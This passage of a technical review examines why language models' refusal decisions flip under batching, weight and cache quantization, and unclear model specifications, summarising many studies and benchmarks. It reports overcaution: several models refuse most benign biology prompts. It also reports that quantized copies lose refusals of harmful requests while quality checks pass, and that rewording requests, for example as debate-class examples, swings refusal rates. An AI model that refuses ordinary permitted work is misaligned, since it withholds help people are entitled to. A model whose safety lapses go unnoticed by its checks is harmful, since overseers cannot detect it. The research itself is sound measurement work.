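| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 | 193 |
| SGLang, standard | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 | 206 |
| Vosti | 296 | 296 |

Both production modes worked in every comparison for the Llama model but failed in about a third of comparisons for the Gemma model. A mismatch in the last bit seldom changes a word, so these figures are not rates of changed replies. Qin and colleagues traced some of the failures to an attention kernel that changes its method according to the longest request in the batch. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, describes the feature as a beta version and lists the models on which it has been validated, which include Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3.

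Even a perfect batch-invariant kernel leaves some arbitrariness. When refusing and complying are nearly tied for a request, the fixed order of addition determines the outcome for every user, although another order would have been just as legitimate. The guarantees from Qin and colleagues and from Zhao and colleagues also hold only for one combination of hardware and software, so an operator who buys new processors could change the decision on such a request for everyone at once.

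### How often batching changes a refusal

The studies above count changed tokens, scores or texts. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, by the independent researcher Sahil Kadadekar, examines refusals in four linked studies, all at temperature zero. Three of its six test collections cover safety (harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and questions that probe for social bias), and the other three cover capability (knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness). The safety rates only approximate refusal flip rates, because a changed answer to a bias question counts as a safety change but is not a refusal flip.

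The first study scored 31,410 replies from three models with one to three billion parameters. Changing the batch altered 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels. In a smaller repeat on prompts chosen to be more sensitive, the figures were 1.68% and 0.42%. Taken at face value, these results suggest that changing the batch affects refusals more often than other answers.

But only 17 of the 63 changes that Kadadekar reviewed by hand were real, which implies an overall rate of about 0.16%. The paper does not split this corrected rate between safety and capability prompts, so we cannot tell how much of the original gap would remain. The rate is also far below Larsen's 5% to 12% at temperature zero, which came from five runs of harmful requests only.

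The first study mostly sent requests at the same time, which does not ensure that the server processed them together. Kadadekar therefore also submitted some prompts explicitly as one batch. This changed 0.80% of safety labels, and the results matched those of the earlier method 99.4% of the time.

The second study extended the comparison to 15 models and 127,224 records, and the excess on safety prompts disappeared. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Between zero and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model. The type of alignment training did not explain the differences between models (p = 0.942), though 15 models are too few to rule out a connection.

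Models whose replies changed more often under batching also tended to be more fragile, with a correlation of 0.909 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.97). Some of this correlation is built in, because a label can change only if the text does. The study also scored replies by automatic pattern matching, which can mistake a reworded refusal for a flip, and this error has more chances to occur in models that reword more often. Text changes are still a convenient warning sign, because a developer can detect them without a judge to label the replies.

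In the third study, Kadadekar kept the batch at eight requests and varied which other requests were in it. Across 14,250 records, the mix had no detectable overall effect. One would expect little effect at a constant batch size, because the other requests can influence a reply only through how the kernels divide up the work. But the study could not have detected a change smaller than 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate from the first study. Kadadekar could also confirm for only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch. The study therefore rules out only a large effect of mixing users' requests.

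The third study found few flips, but 28 of the 31 went in the unsafe direction (95% interval 75% to 97%). In the second study, more changes went the other way, with 159 from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The first study's corrected list had 26 unsafe changes and 18 safe ones. The direction probably depends on the models and prompts, and the evidence does not support a general claim that batching makes models less safe.

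In the fourth study, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 cases from the first study in which the label had appeared to change, using both vLLM's standard kernels and its batch-invariant ones. With the standard kernels, 22 labels and 25 texts changed. With the batch-invariant kernels, no label or text changed. The unchanged texts are especially convincing evidence that the order of addition caused the flips on this system, because comparing texts does not depend on any scoring method. The 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often flips happen, because Kadadekar picked cases that had appeared to flip before.

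These rates may not carry over to commercial chatbots. Most of the models tested had between one and three billion parameters, a single reviewer made the hand corrections, and the test of the cause used one version of vLLM on one type of processor. Larger models are not clearly more consistent. Chu and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters changed tokens at about the same rate as a Llama model with one billion, and the model that produced 80 different accounts of Feynman's life was far larger. None of these experiments shows whether that model's refusals would vary too. Kadadekar considers batching a smaller risk than quantization but still advises operators to test refusals with the batch settings they use.

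### A low rate at large volume

A rate of 0.16% is one request in 625. At the scale of a popular chatbot, that could still be a lot of people. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. Suppose that 1% of them resembled the prompts in Kadadekar's first study, that the model answered at temperature zero, and that the corrected rate applied. Then

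2.5 billion × 0.01 × 0.0016 = 40,000 changed decisions a day

Each of these users would get a different decision than if the model had processed their request alone. The 1% is an invented figure, and the result is proportional to it. If the changes split as in the second study, about 13,500 of the 40,000 would be answers to requests the model would otherwise have refused, compared with about 36,000 if they split as in the third.

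The assumption about temperature matters most. When a chatbot samples its words at random, users already get different decisions on borderline requests, and batching changes the odds only slightly. A user whose chance of refusal rises from 50% to 50.1% is barely affected. Batching matters more in applications and safety tests that use temperature zero because their developers want the same input to give the same result.

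Such tests can easily miss the effect. If batching changes the decision on 0.16% of prompts and each change is independent, a test that compares 100 prompts alone and in a batch has an 85% chance of finding no change. With 1,000 prompts the chance is still 20%. A tester needs about 1,900 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed decision.

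## Storing the model at lower numerical precision

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. This causes much larger rounding errors than batching, which changes only the last digits of a calculation. A quantized copy has the same errors every time it runs, so finding them requires comparing the copy with the original rather than repeating a request.

### How quantization works

Chat models usually store each weight as a 16-bit number. At 4 bits, a weight can take only sixteen values. A common method splits the weights into small groups and spaces the sixteen values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group. If those two weights are −0.30 and 0.45, the values are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0.05. If the largest weight were 3.00 instead, the values would be 0.22 apart, and 0.04 would become 0.14. One unusually large weight therefore makes the rounding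 coarser for its whole group.

With 64 weights per group, this format takes about 4.5 bits per weight, including each group's scale. An eight-billion-parameter model shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4.5, small enough for many laptops.

An operator can also quantize the key-value cache, the model's working memory for a conversation. For each earlier token, every layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so it doesn't have to recompute them. In long conversations the cache can take up most of the memory. Quantizing the cache doesn't change the weights, so a provider can do it without releasing a new model.

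### Averages hide changes in both directions

The usual check on a quantized copy is whether its average score has dropped, but this can miss many changed answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with copies made by six quantization methods. Across seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one method, which used 8 bits for the weights, left nearly all answers unchanged.

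The gains match the losses even though these models have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, which here means the gap in probability between the two most likely options. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones, and enough of the changed wrong answers became right to offset the losses. When the only possible decisions are refusing and answering, every wrong decision that changes becomes right.

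The same thing happens with refusals. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, ran eleven models with quantized caches at temperature zero. On 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a 4-bit cache lowered Mistral 7B's refusal rate only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the reported flip rate was 20.2%.

That flip rate is a share of the original refusals, not of all requests. The model refused 114 requests with the full-precision cache. With the 4-bit cache, it answered 23 of those (20.2%) and refused 16 that it had answered with the full-precision cache. In total, 39 of the 320 decisions changed, a pairwise disagreement of 12.2%. The paper also lists 20.2% under a second heading, which it defines as lost refusals as a share of all requests, but by that definition the figure should be 7.2%.

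### Nearly equivalent copies and broken ones

The table gives results from Xu and colleagues for the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, with counts calculated from their percentages. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model and cache precision | Perplexity before and after | Requests refused before and after | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Decisions changed |
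|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4 bits | 7.73, 7.85 | 515, 514 | 1 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4 bits | 6.43, 7.18 | 484, 491 | 4 | 11 | 2.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 4 bits | 3.70, 4.08 | 378, 378 | 40 | 40 | 15.4% |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 5.22, 5.37 | 328, 322 | 50 | 44 | 18.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 4 bits | 6.52, 44,985 | 515, 52 | 465 | 2 | 89.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2 bits | 7.73, 2,589 | 515, 42 | 473 | 0 | 91.0% |

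Mistral 7B with a 4-bit cache is nearly equivalent to the original on every relevant average in the study. Its perplexity rose by 3%, and its refusal rate fell by 1.2 points on AdvBench and 2.2 on HarmBench. On 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, its refusal rate went from 7.2% to 6.8%. An operator who tolerates a three-point change in refusal rate would accept the quantized version, although it decides nearly one in five AdvBench requests differently from the original.

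The flip rates in the last two rows reflect damage to the model, because the two versions are not equally good. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen 2.5 7B could hardly predict text. It stopped refusing 90% of the harmful requests it had refused before, and it refused 97.2% of the safe ones, up from 4.8%.

The number of bits alone does not determine whether a model stays nearly equivalent to the original. Qwen 2.5 7B had already broken down at 6 bits, while Gemma 2 9B still refused 98.3% of the AdvBench requests at 3 bits. Qwen lost refusals even with an 8-bit cache when Xu and colleagues ran it in vLLM on 100 AdvBench requests. It lost 7 of its 99 refusals with one 8-bit format and 30 with the other, which keeps fewer digits. In a separate test, a simulated 8-bit cache lowered its instruction-following score from 69.5% to 59.9%, so this model was hardly equivalent at 8 bits either.

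A model's size does not reliably predict how many of its refusal decisions will change at lower precision. On HarmBench, a 4-bit cache changed 12.2% of decisions for Mistral 7B, 0.9% for Gemma 2 9B, and 4.4% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to where each one represents refusal. Refusing depends on a small part of a model's internal state. If the numbers in that part are small and share a scale with a few very large ones, rounding can erase them, as in the weight example above. Perplexity averages over the whole state, so it may hardly change. Giving each number in the most sensitive layer of Gemma 2 9B its own scale restored the lost refusals. This helped less in other models, so shared scales are only part of the explanation.

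### From a margin to the chance of a flip

In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav model quantization as random noise added to the margin. A decision with margin m has margin m + ε after quantization, where ε follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The decision flips if the noise is large enough to push the margin past zero, so

chance of a flip = Φ(−z), where z = |m| / σ

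Here Φ(−z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below −z.

| Margin divided by noise scale (z) | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

The expected flip rate is the average of these chances over all requests. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests have z = 0.5, another 100 have z = 2, and the rest have z above 4. About 18 decisions should flip, 15 of them among the first 50 requests. The flip rate therefore depends mainly on how many requests have margins near zero, and *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the same account. If about half of these near-zero margins are on the refusal side, flips to refusal and flips to an answer roughly cancel, and the refusal rate barely changes.

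Shewale and colleagues tested the formula on reward models rather than on refusals, with the margin being the difference between the scores of two replies. They estimated σ from the changes in margin between each original model and its 4-bit copy. Quantization changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of 2,985 choices, depending on the model and the method. In one Llama-based model with a billion parameters, 60 choices changed from correct to incorrect and 59 from incorrect to correct, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

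The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of model and method. For that Llama-based model, it predicted that 7.3% of choices in a held-out half of the data would flip, but 3.8% did. The researchers also asked three chat models to pick the better of two replies, using the scores for the words "A" and "B" as the margin. On this task, the formula sometimes predicted too few flips. In the worst case, it predicted 23.6%, but the true rate was 37.6%. Refusals probably resemble this second task more, because they too depend on the scores a chat model gives to words.

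Applying the formula to refusals means assuming that one number, such as the gap between the model's scores for words that open a refusal and words that open an answer, captures the whole decision. This is doubtful for a reasoning model, whose decision can form anywhere in its chain of thought. The noise must also average zero and be equally large for firm and borderline decisions.

The evidence on the last assumption is mixed. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues on 16 language models in which quantization mostly shrank the margins. Shrinking alone cannot flip a decision, because the margin keeps its sign, but it makes the decision easier for any remaining noise to flip. In the small decision model that *Sirius-Tiamat* itself tests, rounding mainly shifted all margins in one direction, by 0.02 at 8 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits. This kind of shift changes the average as well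 as individual decisions.

The bell curve fits well in some cases. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports that, with σ fitted to the data, the curve matched the rate of changed tokens in two language models to within 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points on average. An answer can still change when the margin is large. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), a 4-bit copy changed 11 of the 18,125 answers about which the original model was at least 90% confident.

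Razan and Shivam seem to have run the only direct test on refusals. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, they found that real 4-bit rounding caused more flips than they predicted from random noise in the weights, so the formula may well give too low a figure for refusals.

Measuring the flip rate on a sample is more accurate than predicting it with the formula. In Shewale and colleagues' tests, the rate on a sample of 200 problems came within about one percentage point of the rate on the remaining problems, while the formula was off by 2.35 points. The margin is more useful for choosing which requests to check.

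Even that use depends on the copy keeping most of its accuracy. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers to 8 bits with several software tools. For the two classifiers that kept most of their accuracy, Rane compared pairs of images in which one image's label changed and the other's did not, and the changed image had the smaller margin in at least 90% of pairs. For the other two, which conversion badly damaged, the figure fell as low as 63%, because the damaged models also changed confident decisions.

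### Stable quality scores and falling refusal rates

Some quantized copies still write well but refuse much less often than the original models. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for such cases among 45 quantized copies of six models with up to seven billion parameters. Kadadekar measured quality by how coherent the copies' replies were and how closely they matched reference texts, and measured safety partly by how often the copies refused harmful requests.

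In nine copies, the refusal rate fell by at least 12 points while quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round. The study included 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies in total.

| Copy | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
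| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A 4-bit copy is unlikely to be better than its original, so an eight-point improvement casts doubt on the quality score. An operator who relied on that score would still have approved the copy. No other combination of quality and safety measures was reliable either. In each of the 36 that Kadadekar tried, the two measures were positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others.

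The refusal results seem more reliable. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and all nine copies stayed on the list when its labels were used. But no person checked the labels, and Kadadekar reports only changes in refusal rates. A fall of 20.9 points means that at least 20.9% of decisions changed, and the true share is higher if some requests changed in the other direction.

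None of these nine copies is nearly equivalent to the original if the definition includes the refusal rate. A developer who checks only quality would still treat them as interchangeable with the original.

### Rounding error compared with random noise

A drop in refusals might come from the particular errors that rounding introduces, or any disturbance of the same size might cause it. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Ege Kaya tried to distinguish these explanations using three chat models with three to four billion parameters each.

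The study had two main tests, both at temperature zero. The first used 562 harmful requests. For each one, a copy of the same model with its refusal behaviour removed wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and the model under test continued from there. The second used 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into complying, and the models under test wrote the whole reply themselves. A judge model decided whether each reply did what the user had asked.

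Rounding to 4 bits shifted the compliance rates of two models in opposite directions. On the first test, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate from 18.0% to 24.2%. On the second, it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's rate from 45.0% to 34.8%, with 54 prompts changing from compliance to non-compliance and 13 changing the other way. The rounded Llama model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it had not become better at recognising harm.

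Kaya then made altered versions of both models by calculating the rounding error in every weight and changing the pattern, sign or size of the errors. Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of weights in three versions, and replaced them with random noise of the same overall size in three others. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the compliance rate.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, first test | Llama-3.2-3B, second test |
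|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same errors at half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Same errors at double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Same errors with opposite sign | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six shuffled or random versions, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six shuffled or random versions, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

On average, the shuffled and random versions hardly shifted. They would have shifted the same way as the real copies if any disturbance of this size had the same effect. The effect of the real errors grew with their size and appeared to reverse when their sign was reversed, although neither reversal was statistically significant on its own. The direction of each shift therefore depended on the specific rounding errors.

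Random noise still changed how often the Llama model complied. One shuffled version lowered compliance by 7.3 points, and one random version raised it by 6.5 points. Six versions per model are too few to show how unusual a shift of 10 points is. The formula from *The Vulnerability Window* treats the error on each request as an independent random draw, but a real copy has only one set of errors, which can shift decisions on many requests in the same direction.

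Whether a 4-bit copy's refusal rate shifts can depend on the rounding method used. AWQ shifted the Qwen model's rate by 4.8 points but barely moved the Llama model's. Q4_K_M, a format from the program llama.cpp, changed neither rate significantly. Kadadekar similarly found that Q4_K_M never moved a refusal rate by more than three points, according to the main judge. But Q4_K_M still changed the label on 15.8% of prompts for the Qwen model and 11.5% for the Llama model. These changes went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the overall refusal rates.

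The data used to prepare a copy can also matter. Rane made two 8-bit copies of one image classifier with the same method, but used a different random sample of 256 images to set the scales for each. The copies disagreed with each other on 3.4% of test images, almost as often as the first copy disagreed with the original (4.1%). There is no reason to prefer either sample, so choosing between them is as arbitrary as choosing a training seed. None of these studies made a comparable measurement for refusals.

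In Kaya's first test, even 8-bit weights changed the judge's label on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model, though the compliance rate changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. The test forced a compliant opening, which puts many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so decisions on ordinary requests would probably change less often. The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with Kaya's own labels on 78% to 90% of replies, and a 128-token limit cut many replies short.

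Random sampling can hide most of this disagreement from users. When Kaya repeated the first test at temperature 0.7, two replies from the original Llama model received different labels on 18.9% of prompts. One reply from the original and one from its 4-bit copy received different labels on 19.4%. For the Qwen model, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%. Neither increase was statistically significant, so most of the disagreement between the original's reply and the copy's came from sampling.

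## Unclear rules and borderline requests

Random sampling, batching and rounding mostly change decisions that were already close to the boundary between refusing and answering. A request may be near that boundary because the developer's written rules do not settle it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the documents they use in training to describe how their models should behave, called model specifications or constitutions. If two rules conflict or a rule is vague, training may reward a refusal in one case and an answer in a similar one, which could leave the model's decisions on such requests close to the boundary.

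### Requests that set values against each other

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic had identified in Claude's conversations with users. For each pair, a model wrote a user request in which serving one value meant giving up some of the other. One request asked for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The researchers then added versions in which the user leaned towards one value or the other. After removing failed attempts and near-duplicates, they had about 300,000 requests.

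Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value in a request, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale from 0 (a reply that strongly opposes the value) to 6 (one that strongly favours it), and the researchers used these scales to score the replies. The disagreement on a request is

disagreement = max over the two values of SD(r₁, …, r₁₂)

where r₁ to r₁₂ are the twelve models' scores for a value and SD is their standard deviation. If six models score 6 and six score 3, the disagreement is 1.5, the study's threshold for a high level. Over 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

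To relate disagreement to the rules, Zhang and colleagues checked replies from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judge models read the whole document and voted on each reply. A reply failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for three samples of 1,000 requests.

| Sample | All five replies pass | Some pass, some fail | All five fail |
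|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative, showing how often none of the five replies complied. Among the OpenAI models, this rose from 0.7% of requests with low disagreement to 9.7% of those with the highest. Under clear rules it should fall as disagreement grows, because widely differing replies are more likely to include at least one that complies. Some high-disagreement requests exposed contradictions in the rules. The Model Spec told models to assume good intentions but also restricted dangerous information, so either refusing or answering a risky question with a legitimate research use could break a rule.

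Contradictions this severe account for only a small part of the disagreement. In the bottom row, all five replies passed for 17.9% of requests, so the rules allowed several different answers. For example, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items for self-defence, but only some suggested safer alternatives. For another 77%, the judges passed some replies and failed others. An acceptable answer was therefore possible in their view, and some models failed to give one, which looks more like error than like a rule nobody could follow.

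Conflicting rules can also produce a stable decision. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although no topic was off limits under the Model Spec.

The study measured which values a reply favoured, so many of the disagreements it found are not about refusal. Its requests were designed to be difficult, and the models differ in size and training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that they cannot attribute the disagreement to gaps in the rules alone.

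### Different readings of the same rule

The three judges often disagreed about what the Model Spec required. Claude Sonnet 4 found fault with 48.1% of 5,000 replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42. In one disputed case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini accepted the refusal because the Model Spec allowed models to push back when a request went against the user's interests. Claude objected because the document also allowed models to transform text that the user supplied.

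*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) tested how much the wording of a rule contributes to such disputes. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and had five open models judge whether replies from real chatbot conversations followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

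The researchers then had one model read each rule in twelve ways borrowed from legal interpretation, such as following its literal text or its purpose. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when all twelve readings gave the same verdict, to 1, when the verdicts split evenly. Rewording five of the most disputed rules lowered average disagreement from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

One of those rules originally required every reply to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The new version said replies must not "promote or condone" them. A soup recipe neither opposes nor promotes cruelty, so it arguably breaks the old rule but clearly satisfies the new one. Some disagreement may therefore come from careless drafting rather than hard moral questions. The new rule also demands less, although most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning. He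 et al. did not train a model on the reworded rules, so we don't know whether its refusals would have become more stable.

Clear principles do not guarantee consistent training labels either. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied two public datasets in which people had chosen the better of two replies. They separated cases where all the relevant principles favoured the same reply from cases where the principles conflicted or did not help. Annotators frequently made arbitrary choices, and they disagreed even when the principles agreed. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that in such cases the annotators misread or ignored the principles. A model trained on those labels would learn from conflicting examples even where the written policy gives a clear answer.

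### Do models refuse the same requests?

The 141 prompts in RefusalBench, the biology benchmark from Weidener and colleagues, form 47 sets of three. Each set keeps the task the same and varies the risk. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a common human protein in the benign version, a tuberculosis protein in the borderline version and a bacterial toxin on a US government control list in the dual-use version. Dual-use research has legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause harm. The table shows how often six of the 19 models refused each kind of prompt, and how often they refused the 15 plainly harmful prompts from a separate test.

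| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All three | Plainly harmful | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% | 0.79 |
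| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96% | 0.13 |

Youden's J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. Kimi K2.6 refuses almost everything and hardly distinguishes dangerous targets from harmless ones, so its top rank by overall refusal rate makes it look more careful than it is. Grok 4.20 has the highest J but ranks only seventh of the 19 models by overall rate.

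J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though the prompts describe legitimate research. Gemini 3.1 Pro's J is 0.13 with the dual-use prompts, but 0.92 if the plainly harmful prompts replace them. Which model is best calibrated therefore depends partly on whether models should refuse dual-use requests, a policy question that can't be settled with the benchmark.

These six models nearly always refuse the plainly harmful prompts, while three other models refused hardly any of them. The six differ widely on dual-use research and just as widely on the benign prompts, which concern ordinary human proteins. Unclear cases could explain the disagreement over dual-use research, but probably not the disagreement over benign prompts. GPT-5.5 even refused benign prompts slightly more often than borderline ones.

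Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are close to equivalent in RefusalBench. Both refused 75.0% of the time, and their decisions differed in only six of 703 paired replies, with each model refusing three times when the other did not. A shared filter on Anthropic's servers could explain this, since 99.8% of the Claude refusals had the same reason code. Opus 4.7 differed from Opus 4.6 in 113 pairs, and 112 of those were new refusals. Such a one-sided change suggests a stricter policy or threshold, because arbitrary differences would probably go both ways.

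*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) compared four models on requests for dishonest rhetoric, such as answering a claim with a personal attack. The benchmark combines 80 claims with 15 prompt templates, and each model responded to every combination five times. Refusal rates correlated at 0.68 between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and between −0.13 and 0.13 for every other pair. The low correlations are not very informative, because DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only 0.3% of the time and Grok 4.3 only 0.1%, leaving almost no variation to correlate.

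Whether Claude and GPT-5.5 refused depended mostly on how the user framed the request. Average refusal rates for the 80 claims differed by only 11 percentage points, while changing the framing could shift a model's rate by nearly 100 points.

| Framing | Templates | Claude Opus 4.7 refused | GPT-5.5 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a named fallacy | 3 | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Same, for a political campaign | 3 | 85.2% | 100.0% |
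| Same, as examples for debate students | 3 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Same, with a stated aim to manipulate | 3 | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| Choice of three fallacies | 1 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Deflection with no fallacy named | 1 | 67.5% | 2.0% |
| Same, for a political campaign | 1 | 72.0% | 90.8% |
| All | 15 | 47.3% | 52.8% |

The two models' overall refusal rates differ by only 5.5 points, but the models disagree far more often than that. If each model replies once to the same template, the chance that one refuses and the other doesn't is at least as large as the gap between their refusal rates on that template. That gap averages 16 points across the 15 templates, so the models must disagree in at least 16% of these pairs of replies.

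Claude and GPT-5.5 come from companies with different policies and training methods, so they should disagree more than two nearly equivalent models would. The 16% is a minimum for this pair and does not measure how often nearly equivalent models conflict. The correlation of 0.68 is also hard to compare with the 0.811 that Chang and colleagues found between pretraining runs on the same data, because they used different prompts and corrected for sampling noise.

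### Predicting refusals and rewording requests

If a model could reliably predict its own refusals, developers could find unstable requests by asking it. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests, each in three wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the request in a fresh conversation. The table shows how often the predictions were right, with requests grouped by how often the model refused them.

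| Replies that were refusals | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

The two middle groups contain requests that the model refused in one or two of three replies. For these requests, always predicting the more common decision would be right two-thirds of the time, and none of the models did much better. Gondil also found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that decisions are rarely truly ambiguous. But three replies can only give rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the test could hardly have found such requests.

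Gondil had also assigned each request a harm level in advance. The models refused 0.3% of the "borderline" requests and 57% of the "likely harmful" ones. Sonnet 4 made wrong predictions for 9.0% of the borderline requests and 20.7% of the likely harmful ones, so the requests Gondil had labeled borderline were not the hardest to predict.

GPT-5.2 gave mixed decisions on 75 of the 300 requests, and the two Claude models on 32 to 38. These figures reflect both rewording and random sampling. *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) uses the term prompt multiplicity for cases where different prompts perform equally well on average but produce different individual outputs. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on multiple-choice medical questions with the options in different orders. The model's accuracy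 stayed at about 35%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but its answer changed on about 60% of the questions.

Rewording a sensitive request can change what the user is asking for, so a fairer test for refusals would vary the operator's standing instructions, which users normally don't see. Weidener and colleagues tried four versions of these instructions on 36 of their biology prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points for two Claude models and by 27 to 87 points for three others. Differences that large mean the versions were not equivalent for those three models, so the experiment does not yet measure prompt multiplicity in refusals.

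### Comparison with human disagreement

People also disagree about what is harmful. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports labels for a deliberately difficult set of prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified. Of the 225 prompts labelled by more than one person, 27.5% received both safe and harmful labels. Agreement was strongest on the clearest cases.

Not all of this disagreement is reasonable. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, analysed 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others disagreed about whether a model that changes the subject has done enough, which the instructions left unclear. Raters also seemed to have different values. Those with a college education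 tended to object when a model suggested tea for a cough, while those with less education tended to accept it. The rate at which people disagree therefore overstates how many requests are truly contested.

It is also a comparison between different people, each of whom might give the same answer every time. The closest human equivalent of a flip is one person changing their answer to the same request, which neither study reports.

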